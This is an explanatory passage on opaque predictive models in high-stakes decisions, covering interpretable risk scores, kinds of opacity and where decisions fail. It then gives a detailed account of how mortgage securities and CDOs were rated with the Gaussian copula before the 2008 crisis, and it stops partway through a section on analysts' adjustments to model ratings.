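# Opaque predictive models in high-stakes decisions: failures in mortgage ratings, parole, bail and air-quality reporting

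## What makes a predictive model opaque, and how a decision based on one can go wrong

A predictive model is a procedure that uses known facts to estimate something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying, that the police will arrest a prisoner again after release, or that the air over a city is unsafe to breathe. Many of these models produce a risk score, a number that ranks people or securities by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. Banks, hospitals, courts and parole boards use risk scores routinely, and the people with most at stake often have no way to see how the scores are calculated. In four cases from the United States, a model contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a harmful decision: the credit ratings behind the 2008 mortgage crisis, a parole denial in New York, a release on bail in San Francisco, and air-quality readings during the California wildfires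 of 2018. Each case raises the questions of what failed and who was held responsible.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019), a tutorial by two Duke University researchers, distinguishes high-stakes decisions from others by how much harm a mistake does. A misread handwritten digit or a badly chosen advertisement does no lasting damage, so a model can make many such errors and still be acceptable. Bail and loan decisions are high-stakes because even one error may be unacceptable.

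### A score that anyone can add up

Some risk scores fit on an index card. Rudin and Carlson reproduce one called 2HELPS2B, which estimates the chance that a patient in intensive care will soon have a seizure. It assigns points to six findings, most of which come from an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. An algorithm chose the findings from a large collection and set the points.

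| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any pattern with a frequency above 2 cycles per second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any of three patterns abbreviated LPD, LRDA and BIPD | 1 |
| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total converts into a risk of seizure: less than 5% for 0 points, 11.9% for 1, 26.9% for 2, 50.0% for 3, 73.1% for 4, 88.1% for 5, and 95.3% for 6 or more. A patient with a previous seizure, epileptiform discharges and brief rhythmic discharges scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which gives a risk of 73.1%. The model estimates that about 73 of every hundred patients with 4 points will have a seizure, but it does not identify which patients those will be.

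A doctor who doubts the result can redo the sum, see which finding contributed most, and question the points assigned to each finding. 2HELPS2B is therefore an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow how it gets from inputs to output and redo the calculation.

### Three ways to be opaque

In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell divided the opacity of algorithms into three kinds, which arise from secrecy, complexity, and a lack of the training needed to read the model. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* calls her article incredibly influential.

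The simplest cause of opacity is secrecy. The owner knows how the model works but will not disclose it, usually because the formula is a trade secret, which is commercial information that the law protects for as long as its owner keeps it confidential. *The Right to a Glass Box*, a law review article (Garrett and Rudin, 2024), describes two American courts that ruled in opposite ways on access to software that interprets mixtures of DNA from several people. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose its program's source code. Doubts about the program's accuracy came to light, and the office stopped using it. A Pennsylvania appeals court had earlier refused to let independent scientists review a similar program, stressing that nobody could market the software if it were available for free.

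A model can also be opaque because it is complex, and a court order to disclose it does little to help. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic and, as Rudin and Carlson note, can contain millions of adjustable numbers. Even if the owner published all of them, a reader could not trace why the network classified one x-ray as showing pneumonia and not another.

The last kind of opacity depends on the reader. A judge who has no training in statistics, or who never received the manual, may not understand even a short, public model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from COMPAS, a set of proprietary risk scores that Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to courts, prisons and parole boards. Its score for the risk of a new arrest leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed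 to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know they should.

A model can be opaque in several of these ways at once, and to some people but not others. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that a person could follow if the company released it. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar whom Garrett and Rudin quote, calls a system a black box if the person whom the data describe cannot access the data or the algorithm, or if the algorithm is too complex to restate as rules that person could understand. Access to the data matters because a prisoner who had the whole formula but could not see the answers on his own form would still be unable to check his score.

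Rudin defines a black box model more narrowly, as a predictive model that is either too complicated for a person to follow or kept secret by its owner. A published points score is therefore not a black box, even if a judge misunderstands it. This narrower definition makes it easier to sort cases.

The usual remedy for a black box is a post-hoc explanation, a simpler account of what the model did. Often this is a small model fitted to the black box's outputs. The explanation can give the wrong reasons. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant it denied her loan because of factors A and B, when the decision depended on other factors. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the black box nine times in ten is wrong the tenth time, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is the wrong one. She concludes that interpretable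 models should replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions, a claim that has its own literature and critics.

The field's terminology can mislead newcomers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, so even specialists struggle to follow. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because people can inspect its calculation directly.

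### Four places where a decision can fail

Opacity describes how much people can see of a model, which is not enough to explain why a decision based on it went wrong. Banks have for years separated the possible causes in model risk management, which, according to *How Things Go Wrong*, deals with decisions that rest on "incorrect, misapplied, or misused models". A slightly finer division works better for the cases here: the inputs, the model, the presentation of the output, and how a decision-maker uses it.

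An input error is a wrong fact fed into a model that then calculates as designed. If a nurse forgets to tick "brief rhythmic discharges" for the patient above, the total drops from 4 to 2 and the risk from 73.1% to 26.9%. Longer forms make such errors more likely. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS and supposes that clerks mistype 1% of entries. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 6% for a form with six entries. The 1% is her assumption, not a measured rate, and many wrong entries would barely change a score.

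A model error is a wrong assumption, formula or piece of code inside the model. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) retells the best-known example, which Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. Inspection showed that an algorithm for judging pneumonia patients' risk classed those with a history of asthma as low-risk. The records were accurate, but doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, so the data linked asthma with survival. The mistake was to assume that past outcomes showed how dangerous the illness would be without that care. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people.

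Presentation is how a model's result is reported to the reader. The seizure patient's result could reach the ward as "4", "73.1%" or "high", and each would prompt a different reaction. A true figure can also mislead. Rudin and Carlson imagine a cancer test that catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, and they point out that for a disease rarer than 1% it would be more accurate to tell everyone that they are well. If 500 people out of 100,000 are ill, the test flags 495 of them along with 995 healthy people, so about two out of three people with a positive result are healthy. A reader told only that the test is "99% accurate" would take a positive result as near-certain.

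A decision can also go wrong when someone acts on the model's output. A doctor who applied the seizure score to healthy outpatients would get a percentage with no evidence behind it, because the score is meant for patients in intensive care. Officials in courts and prisons can normally override the score's recommendation, and they can go wrong by never doing so or by doing so badly. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022) describes a model that a parole board treated as one more piece of evidence, and raises the question of whether the model or the board is to blame if someone released on that basis commits a serious crime. A model cannot be blamed in any sense that matters to a victim, so it is more useful to ask whether the fault lies with whoever filled in the form, designed the formula, chose the wording of the output or signed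 the decision.

An open model can fail at every one of these places. Publishing the seizure table does not stop a nurse from missing a box, but openness changes who can catch the mistake and how soon. Garrett and Rudin argue that lawyers and judges cannot detect errors in the underlying data unless they can interpret the model. This is plausible, though anyone who holds a form can sometimes see a wrong entry on it. Removing the model would not eliminate opacity either, because nobody can directly observe a judge's reasoning, and Garrett and Rudin call human decision-making biased and fallible.

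So anyone who blames secrecy for a harm has to show both that the formula was secret and that someone with access would have found the mistake in time and been able to act on it. In each of the four cases, we have to ask where the decision failed and whether an open model would have changed the outcome.

### Where the list of cases comes from

This grouping comes mostly from one sentence in the introduction to Rudin's 2018 preprint. In it, she attributes several harms to a lack of transparency and accountability in predictive models: wrongful denials of parole, "poor bail decisions leading to the release of dangerous criminals", and pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe. She also complains generally about wasted resources in fields from medicine to finance. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published her article in May 2019, and it became a standard reference.

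For parole, Rudin cites a 2017 *New York Times* article by Rebecca Wexler, and for pollution, an August 2018 *Sacramento Bee* report. She gives no source for the bail example and names no court, defendant or model. Later in the paper, she cites Wexler and a paper of her own for the claim that typing errors sometimes determine bail outcomes, but that is not evidence that a model set a dangerous person free. In their 2019 tutorial, she and Carlson present the release of a dangerous criminal on bail only as a possibility. A 2017 release in San Francisco fits the description, although Rudin's sentence does not mention it.

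Rudin later compares companies that sell risk scores to the credit rating agencies of the 2008 mortgage crisis. She argues that these companies profit from the scores without necessarily being responsible for the quality of any single prediction, and she sees the same kind of problem in the agencies. Her comparison is mainly about incentives. It is also slightly imprecise, because she describes the agencies as pricing mortgages, when their job was to rate securities backed by mortgages.

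Duke Engineering's podcast *Opening the Black Box* (2019), in which Rudin discusses parole and air quality, identifies the person in the parole case as Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in upstate New York.

| Case | Date | Model | Owner | Decision | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage ratings | 2000–2008 | Rating models for securities built from mortgages | The rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch | Which securities investors treated as safe | Heavy losses on highly rated securities |
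| Parole | 2016 | COMPAS | Northpointe, now Equivant | A New York board's refusal to release Glenn Rodriguez | Extra time in prison after a wrong answer on a form |
| Bail | 2017 | Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | Laura and John Arnold Foundation | A San Francisco court's release of a defendant before trial | A killing soon after the release |
| Air quality | 2018 | BreezoMeter's pollution model | BreezoMeter; Google displayed the readings | Whether Californians near the fires went outdoors | Exposure to smoke under a reading of "good" |

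Unlike the other three, the PSA is a points score with nine factors, and the factors and their points are public.

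## How mortgage securities were modelled and rated, 2000 to 2007

A mortgage-backed security is an investment whose buyers receive the monthly payments on a large pool of home loans. American issuers sold just under $300 billion of these securities without a government guarantee in 2001 and $1.2 trillion in 2006 (Heitfield, 2009, *The Past as Prologue*). Few buyers studied the loans themselves, and most relied on Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three large credit rating agencies, which grade debts by how likely the borrower is to pay. The grades run from AAA, for debts that investors treat as almost free of risk, down through AA and A to BBB, the lowest "investment grade". Grades below BBB are called speculative or "junk". To grade a mortgage security, an agency had to estimate how many of several thousand borrowers would stop paying, and how likely they were to do so at the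 same time.

### From home loans to tranches

A bank that keeps a mortgage waits decades for its money and bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Securitization lets it sell both the payments and the risk. The bank pools mortgages and transfers them to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that does not fail if the bank does. The vehicle buys the mortgages with money from selling securities to investors, and it passes the homeowners' payments on to those investors.

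The vehicle usually sells several classes of security, called tranches, which differ in risk. Each tranche takes losses only after the tranches below it have been wiped out. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical split of 80% senior, 15% mezzanine and 5% equity. Suppose a $100 million pool loses $8 million. The equity investors lose their whole $5 million, the mezzanine investors lose $3 million of their $15 million, and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior investors would lose money only if losses passed $20 million. Because a foreclosed house still sells for something, more than 20% of borrowers would have to default for that to happen. If the lender recovered half of each bad loan, more than 40% would have to default.

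Securities built from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people whose credit records disqualified them from ordinary "prime" lending, gave investors further protection. The loans in the pool could total more than the vehicle owed its investors, and borrowers paid more interest than investors received, which left a surplus to absorb losses. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, found that around four-fifths of a typical subprime security was rated AAA, the same as American government bonds.

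That rating was an opinion about risk, but investment rules relied on it, so it opened the market to investors who could not otherwise have bought. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers faced a minimum-rating requirement on their purchases. Banks could also hold less capital against highly rated securities.

### Rating a pool of mortgages

S&P began rating securitizations in 1978 and Moody's in 1983. S&P based its method on past disasters, and a AAA tranche had to be able to survive defaults as bad as those of the Great Depression. Analysts compared each pool with a benchmark pool of sound loans, and if a pool looked riskier than the benchmark, they required a bigger cushion below the AAA tranche.

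From the mid-1990s the agencies added statistical models of individual loans: Levels at S&P, Mortgage Metrics at Moody's and Resilogic at Fitch. The inputs included the borrower's FICO score, a widely used measure of creditworthiness, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The agencies fitted these models to the payment histories of earlier mortgages. S&P's analysts used the result to scale the Depression scenario up or down for the pool they were rating, not as a forecast of defaults.

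In an example from MacKenzie, 10% of the benchmark pool would default in the AAA scenario, compared with perhaps 40% of a pool of risky, poorly documented subprime loans. If each default cost 45% of the loan, the benchmark pool would lose 4.5% of its value and the subprime pool 18%. The subprime AAA tranche would then need an 18% cushion from lower tranches and the other protections.

These calculations included almost no explicit default correlation, the degree to which borrowers or securities fail together. Once analysts had fixed the scenario, they treated mortgage defaults as independent of one another. This had some justification, because a Depression scenario already includes the mass unemployment that makes people default together. But the method depended on the figure the scaling produced. If analysts chose 40% and the next slump produced 60%, the cushion would be too small for every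 security of that type.

House prices entered the models mainly through the loss on each default. S&P assumed larger losses in the scenarios for higher ratings, since lenders would get less for foreclosed houses in a deep slump. The agencies demanded a bigger cushion against losses for a pool concentrated in one region, so lenders mixed loans from all over the country. This protected each security against trouble in a single city or state, but it also made the securities resemble one another.

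The weak point was the data, because the large databases of loan histories went back only to 1991 and covered no deep nationwide fall in house prices. The agencies had little data on the newer kinds of high-risk mortgage, and no good data on how such loans performed when prices stagnated or fell. The closest thing to a test came in 2000, when the share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments doubled in six months and then stayed high for two years. Most investors still lost nothing, even in the BBB tranches. But house prices kept rising, so borrowers in trouble could sell, and lenders recovered much of their money when they foreclosed. The securities had withstood a mild recession while house prices rose, which was poor evidence of how they would perform if prices fell.

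### Turning BBB tranches into AAA securities

The AAA tranches sold easily, but the BBB tranches were harder to sell. Bankers solved this with the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security built from a pool of other debts and divided into tranches in the same way. The first CDOs, in 1987, pooled corporate junk bonds. In the late 1990s bankers began to fill CDOs with tranches of securities backed by mortgages, aircraft leases and other consumer and business debts. After several types of non-mortgage debt performed badly, bankers turned mostly to mortgages.

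*The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) report of 2011, describes how collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) worked. A CDO manager bought BBB and other low-rated tranches from many mortgage securities and pooled them. The CDO then issued its own tranches, and the agencies rated most of these AAA, although nearly everything in the pool had a lower rating. A Credit Suisse banker told a conference that "we created the investor", meaning the CDO, because nobody had wanted the BBB securities at the price on offer.

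A subprime mortgage entered a pool of several thousand loans, and a BBB tranche carried part of the risk that the pool would perform badly. A CDO bought that tranche and about a hundred like it. If only a few of them failed, investors at the bottom of the CDO absorbed the losses and those at the top received every payment. Investors in the top tranche held a AAA-rated claim on the riskier parts of about a hundred mortgage pools. Some CDOs also bought tranches of other CDOs.

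The safety of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) depended on the BBB tranches they held not failing together. The agencies believed that if one tranche failed, the next had only a very small chance of failing at the same time. Heitfield reports that global sales of CDOs built from asset-backed securities peaked at $308 billion in 2006.

MacKenzie found that all three agencies split the work between two departments. One rated the mortgage securities, and the other rated the CDOs, starting from the first department's grades without going back to the loans. MacKenzie argues that this left these CDOs on the margins of both departments' expertise. It also meant that if the mortgage department scaled the Depression scenario wrongly, its model error became an input error in the CDO department's ratings.

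### The Gaussian copula

The CDO department needed a way to calculate how often many securities would fail together. If each of a hundred borrowers has a 5% chance of default, the chance that twenty default at once still depends on how their defaults are linked. A copula is a mathematical function that describes this dependence and combines the separate probabilities into one joint distribution. A Gaussian copula uses the pattern of dependence found in normal, or bell-curve, variables.

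David Li brought the method to credit risk in *On Default Correlation* (2000), using it to link the times at which different borrowers default. Embrechts recalls Li saying to him at a New York conference in March 1999 that he had started working with copula ideas. *The Gaussian Copula and Modelling Practices in Investment Banking* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces how a family of models for estimating the distribution of losses on a pool of loans or bonds developed around the approach.

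The simplest member of the family has one common risk. Give each borrower a score Y, made of two parts:

Y = √ρ·X + √(1−ρ)·U

X stands for the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and U stands for the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A borrower defaults if Y falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets so that the chance of default is p.

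In a very large pool, individual luck averages out and only X matters. If X is known, the share of borrowers who default is Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·X) / √(1−ρ)). The share is higher when X is lower, so we can find the value of X at which it reaches any given level, then ask how likely the economy is to be at least that bad. This gives the large-pool formula, which Oldrich Vasicek worked out in 1991:

**P(default share above x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ)**

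The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance that any one borrower defaults over the period.
- x is the share of the pool whose default we are asking about.
- ρ is the correlation between two borrowers' scores. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that more defaults arrive together.
- Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.
- Φ⁻¹ runs the other way, from a chance to a value of z. Φ⁻¹(0.05), for example, is −1.645.

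Suppose each borrower has a 5% chance of default and a tranche starts to lose money once 20% of the pool has defaulted. Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.842. At ρ = 0.1, the top of the fraction is −1.645 + 0.949 × 0.842 = −0.846. Dividing by √0.1, or 0.316, gives −2.68, and Φ(−2.68) is about 0.4%, which is the chance that the tranche loses money. At ρ = 0.3, the same steps give −1.72 and a chance of 4.3%.

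| Chance that a borrower defaults (p) | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that over 20% of the pool defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 15% |

The first two rows describe pools with the same average default rate, but the tranche is more than ten times as likely to lose money in the second. In an average economy (X = 0), 4.1% of borrowers default at ρ = 0.1 and only 2.5% at ρ = 0.3, so anyone judging by recent experience could easily take the second pool for the safer one. In a bad economy (X = −2), the shares are 14% and 26%. Conditions that bad or worse occur only a little more than 2% of the time, so a run of good years provides very little information about ρ.

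Nobody can observe ρ directly. For corporate debts, bankers in the late 1990s often used the correlation between two companies' share prices as a stand-in, while others applied a standard figure such as 30%. Later they worked out which correlation would make the model reproduce the market price of a CDO tranche, much as options traders derive volatility from option prices.

The flaws in these models were known within the trade before the crisis. In *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears report that five of the eight modellers they interviewed before the crisis gave a view on the Gaussian copula, and four of the five were critical. A common complaint was that modellers had to use a higher correlation to match market prices for the top tranche than for the middle ones, even though a single pool should have a single correlation. Banks kept the model because accountants,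 risk controllers and other banks used it. A trader who valued a ten-year deal with the standard model could record the expected profit on the first day, which raised that year's bonus.

### Why a CDO of tranches magnifies errors

Applying the formula twice shows what repackaging does. In this example, a CDO owns many mortgage tranches, each of which fails once 20% of its own pool defaults. The CDO's top tranche loses money once 20% of these mortgage tranches have failed. The first calculation gives the chance that one mortgage tranche fails, which becomes p in the second. We assume a correlation of 0.3 between the mortgage tranches throughout.

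| Home loans | Chance that a mortgage tranche fails | Chance that the top CDO tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.016% |
| p = 5%, ρ = 0.3 | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| p = 10%, ρ = 0.3 | 15% | 26% |

On the assumptions in the first row, the top CDO tranche has about a one in 6,300 chance of losing money. If the home loans are more closely correlated and twice as likely to default, the chance is about one in four. That change makes the mortgage tranche about 40 times as risky and the top CDO tranche more than 1,600 times as risky. *The Economics of Structured Finance*, a 2009 article by Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford, drew attention to this kind of magnification. The example is simplified, since it treats a mortgage tranche as either sound or worthless. In general, the error grows because each round of tranching makes the top security depend on rarer events,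 and small changes in assumptions alter the odds of rare events the most.

Even the third row may understate the risk, because its correlation of 0.3 between mortgage tranches is itself a guess. If the same national economy drives all the pools, and each pool already mixes loans from across the country, similar tranches will tend to fail in the same year. As ρ approaches 1, the formula's answer approaches p. The top of the CDO would then be just as likely to lose money as the BBB tranches inside it, and the repackaging would have created no protection. The agencies' penalty for regional concentration was sensible for a single mortgage security, but it had pushed the pools toward the same nationwide mix of loans.

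Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, examined how much data an agency would need to get such a rating right. He simulated pools in which each loan had a 10% chance of default and each default cost 45% of the loan. He set ρ at 0.2 and gave the analyst the correct value, leaving only the default rate to estimate. The senior tranche in his example had a true 0.91% chance of failing each year. With ten years of data, 90% of the estimates fell between 0.12% and 2.66%. With thirty years, that range was still 0.34% to 1.81%. Adding more loans would not have helped, because even a million loans observed in one year reflect only one state of the economy. Heitfield found that an analyst needs about six times as many years of data to rate the tranche as precisely as a single loan with the same chance of default.

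Even a correct estimate of average default risk could mislead. Heitfield compared a single loan with a senior tranche, each with about a 0.9% chance of default. In the worst 2% of economic conditions, the loan's chance of default rose to 7.9% and the tranche's to 46%. An agency that graded by average risk would give the two the same rating. In 2007 S&P was still writing that a AAA corporate bond and a AAA securitized debt should show the same credit quality. An investor could not tell from a letter grade alone that one of two investments with the same rating was much more likely to fail in a general slump, when the rest of a portfolio would be losing money too.

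CDOs were also structured so uniformly that a wrong assumption in one rating was likely to be wrong in many others. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) attributes much of the failure that followed to statistical models that did not account for default correlation across the whole economy.

### What Moody's and S&P ran on CDOs

S&P used a software package called CDO Evaluator. Moody's had long relied on a diversity score, which replaced a pool of related debts with a smaller number of unrelated ones, but it changed its approach over the period. In written testimony, Witt (2010), a former managing director at Moody's, listed four of the company's papers on its methods, from 2000 to 2005. One, from August 2004, sets out a "correlated binomial" distribution, in which one default can make others more likely, whereas an ordinary binomial distribution treats defaults as separate coin tosses. By 2009,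 according to Heitfield, all three agencies relied on normal copula models to rate CDOs. The agencies used crisis scenarios in the first stage, so the popular idea that they ran Li's formula on subprime mortgages is wrong about that stage and only partly right about the second.

The agencies and the banks also used CDO models for different purposes. An agency tried to estimate how often a tranche would really fail, starting from the default records of companies in each rating grade. In the early 1990s, for instance, Moody's put the ten-year default rate at 1.0% for companies rated Aaa (equivalent to AAA) and 4.4% for those rated Baa (equivalent to BBB). A bank was trying to price and hedge a trade, usually in corporate debt, so it adjusted its model until the results matched market prices.

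| | Agencies rating mortgage pools | Agencies rating CDOs | Banks trading CDOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Set the cushion needed for each grade | Grade each tranche of the CDO | Price and hedge a trade |
| Source of default rates | Loan histories, scaled to a past crisis | Past defaults in each rating grade | Market prices |
| Treatment of correlation | Contained in the crisis scenario | An explicit assumption | Share prices at first, then CDO prices |

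The agencies had records of how often companies had defaulted together, but almost no such records for mortgage tranches. MacKenzie quotes a February 2001 report in which Moody's mentions hearing "that no ABS security has ever defaulted" (ABS stands for asset-backed security). This was not strictly true, but defaults had been rare. Their rarity reassured investors, but it also meant that nobody could measure how often such securities failed together. Another two or three calm years would not have provided enough data to do so. The agencies had to use judgement, and Moody's published a paper revisiting its correlation assumptions in June 2005, when the market was already very large.

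### What outsiders could and could not see

Much of the modelling was public. Li had published his paper, Vasicek's formula was well known among modellers, and Moody's described its methods in print. Donald MacKenzie reported in *End of the World Trade*, an essay on the credit crisis, that S&P was willing to give copies of CDO Evaluator to people in the market. A bank could therefore find out in advance what rating a planned CDO was likely to receive.

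This openness let readers check the formula, but it helped sellers more than buyers. Donnelly and Embrechts explain that the issuer makes the senior tranche as large as it can while keeping the AAA rating, so the tranche may only just qualify. A bank with the agency's software could search for the cheapest pool that would still pass. If the software underestimated a type of risk, that search would tend to fill CDOs with it.

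The loans were much harder to examine. Investors could ask for the "loan tapes", the electronic records of every mortgage in a pool, but buyers of the higher tranches almost never did. Those who asked were specialists in the BBB tranches, who stood to lose money early. One told MacKenzie that as late as 2001 to 2003 he might get a week to study the records. If these specialists found too many dangerous loans, they could refuse to buy until the seller changed the pool.

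CDOs removed that check, because their managers paid high prices for BBB tranches and drove the older specialists out. By the middle of the decade, CDOs were buying virtually all of these tranches. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the FCIC that he had relied on the ratings. Michael Lamont, who had jointly run the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' assumptions were right. An investor further along the chain who wanted to assess the risk independently would have had to examine a hundred or more securities, each backed by thousands of loans. Investors could not get the data, partly because sellers controlled them and partly because hardly anyone still asked for them.

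Judgement inside the agencies was even less visible. Griffin and Tang compared an agency's direct model output for CDOs with their own simple simulation, then studied the adjustments the agency made on top of its model. An outsider with the published method could reproduce the model's part of a rating. But the adjustments did not follow from the formula, so even an investor with the software and every loan record could not be sure of arriving at the agency's grade.

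## The failure of the ratings from 2007 and who answered for it

In June 2007 the rating agencies began downgrading mortgage securities and the CDOs built from them. They made more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches. A notch is one step on the rating scale, counting plus and minus grades, so a AAA security that falls ten notches lands at BB+, the highest junk grade. The downgrades continued through 2008, and more than 11,000 of them hit securities rated AAA.

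Large financial companies took some of the heaviest losses. MacKenzie and Spears report that Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. They estimate that it takes a loss of roughly $20 billion to $50 billion to destroy a global bank.

At AIG the damage came before the securities defaulted. A subsidiary with 400 employees had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a particular debt defaults, in return for a regular premium. Swaps on $78 billion of debt covered CDOs that held mortgage securities and other loans, mostly their "super-senior" tranches, which rank above even the AAA tranches. In August 2007 the head of the subsidiary said he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on such deals. Donnelly and Embrechts note that by March 2009 AIG had suffered no losses from defaults on those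 tranches. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral whenever the CDOs fell in market value. The collateral on these swaps grew from $2.7 billion at the end of 2007 to $31.5 billion at the end of September 2008. AIG had also lent out securities in return for cash and invested most of that cash in AAA mortgage securities. When the borrowers asked for about $24 billion back, nobody wanted to buy those mortgage securities. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend AIG up to $85 billion.

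A credit rating estimates default risk, but AIG also needed to estimate how far prices could fall before any default. Donnelly and Embrechts report that until 2007 AIG did not model the risk of having to find cash for collateral. Part of the harm therefore came from how firms used the ratings, and would have occurred even if no super-senior tranche had defaulted. This does not explain the downgrades themselves, and researchers disagree about where the main fault for those lay.

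### The copula and joint defaults

In February 2009 an article in *Wired* called David Li's Gaussian copula "the formula that killed Wall Street". Donnelly and Embrechts wrote partly in reply. They agree that the formula makes extreme events look too independent of one another, and that this is a serious flaw.

The flaw shows up in tail dependence, which measures how likely one borrower is to have an extremely bad result, given that another has had one, as the definition of "extremely bad" becomes stricter and stricter. In a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, this probability shrinks towards zero. In another function, the Gumbel copula, it approaches 2 − 2^(1/θ), where θ sets the strength of the dependence. For θ = 2, that is about 59%.

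Donnelly and Embrechts drew 5,000 random pairs of values from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, each with an overall correlation of about 0.7. Both values were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. At three standard deviations the counts were 1 and 5, which are too small to prove much, but the difference is in the direction the mathematics predicts. An analyst who checked only the correlation would have seen no difference between the two models. Donnelly and Embrechts think many companies would have avoided the AAA tranches of CDOs if they had tested them with an alternative such as the Gumbel copula.

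Even so, they call it "totally preposterous" to blame one man or one model for the crisis. Li had used the Gaussian copula as an example of a more general method. They blame misuse of the mathematics, poor modelling of the housing market, and a market that allowed such complicated products to spread. They therefore criticise the formula more narrowly than *Wired* did.

The inputs to the copula could cause at least as much error as its shape. When S&P introduced its CDO Evaluator software in November 2001, it assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities from the same sector, such as two subprime securities, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry. In the earlier example, the CDO's top tranche loses money once 20% of the CDO's mortgage tranches fail. If each mortgage tranche has a 0.37% chance of failing, a correlation of 0.3 gives the top tranche a 0.016% chance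 of loss. Raising the correlation to 0.7 with the same Gaussian copula increases that chance to 0.4%, about 25 times as high.

### The correlation crisis of May 2005

MacKenzie and Spears focus on the organisations that used the formula rather than on the formula. One of their main pieces of evidence is a market upset two years before the crash, which traders called the "correlation crisis".

Investment banks had been selling customers investments that copied the middle tranches of corporate CDOs. In effect, the customers were insuring those tranches for the banks. This left the banks with more insurance than they wanted, so they sold similar insurance to hedge funds. The hedge funds paid for it by insuring the lowest, "equity" tranches, which brought in more than insurance on the middle tranches cost. The funds sized the two positions so that gains and losses from a general change in companies'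 credit would cancel out. They were still exposed to trouble at one or two companies, since a single default hurts an equity tranche and barely affects the tranche above it.

On 5 May 2005 S&P cut both General Motors and Ford to junk. The market had not expected this, because an American billionaire, Kirk Kerkorian, had invested $870 million in General Motors the day before. A large hedge fund then apparently decided to close its trade. It had to buy back insurance on equity tranches, which pushed that price up, and sell insurance on middle tranches, which pushed that price down. Every fund with the same trade lost on both halves of it, and those that tried to get out made the losses worse. On some days the standard copula model stopped working because no correlation would reproduce market prices.

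The *Wall Street Journal* reported the losses on its front page and described the model's limitations in some detail, but banks kept using it. One modeller explained to MacKenzie and Spears why switching models was difficult. If he invented a much better model and hedged his trades with it, other banks would still be setting prices with the old one, so his hedges would appear wrong and he might lose money for years. A monthly service called Totem added to the pressure to keep the old model. Banks submitted prices for a set of imaginary CDOs and received the other banks' prices in return, and accountants were happy when their own bank was close to the average.

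This is good evidence that experts can keep using a model they distrust, but it is weaker as an explanation of the crash. The trading desks that MacKenzie and Spears studied mostly dealt in corporate debt, and their losses, around a billion dollars per bank, were survivable. The losses that crippled banks came from CDOs of mortgage securities, which other departments usually handled and which few banks modelled closely. Many firms relied on the rating agencies for those CDOs. MacKenzie once asked a senior figure at a firm that managed them which correlation model it used, and found that the firm had no model of its own.

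Other firms studied the agencies' models closely to exploit them. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to search for the highest-yielding, and so usually the riskiest, pool of securities that would still support a big AAA tranche. MacKenzie and Spears argue that this use of the models helped to cause the mass defaults to which the models assigned a low probability.

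### What analysts added to the model's results

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found that one of the three big agencies often departed from its own model, which weakens the defence that the agencies had honestly applied a flawed one. They collected the agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between January 1997 and December 2007 and compared the share of each CDO that the model would have rated AAA with the share that received that rating.

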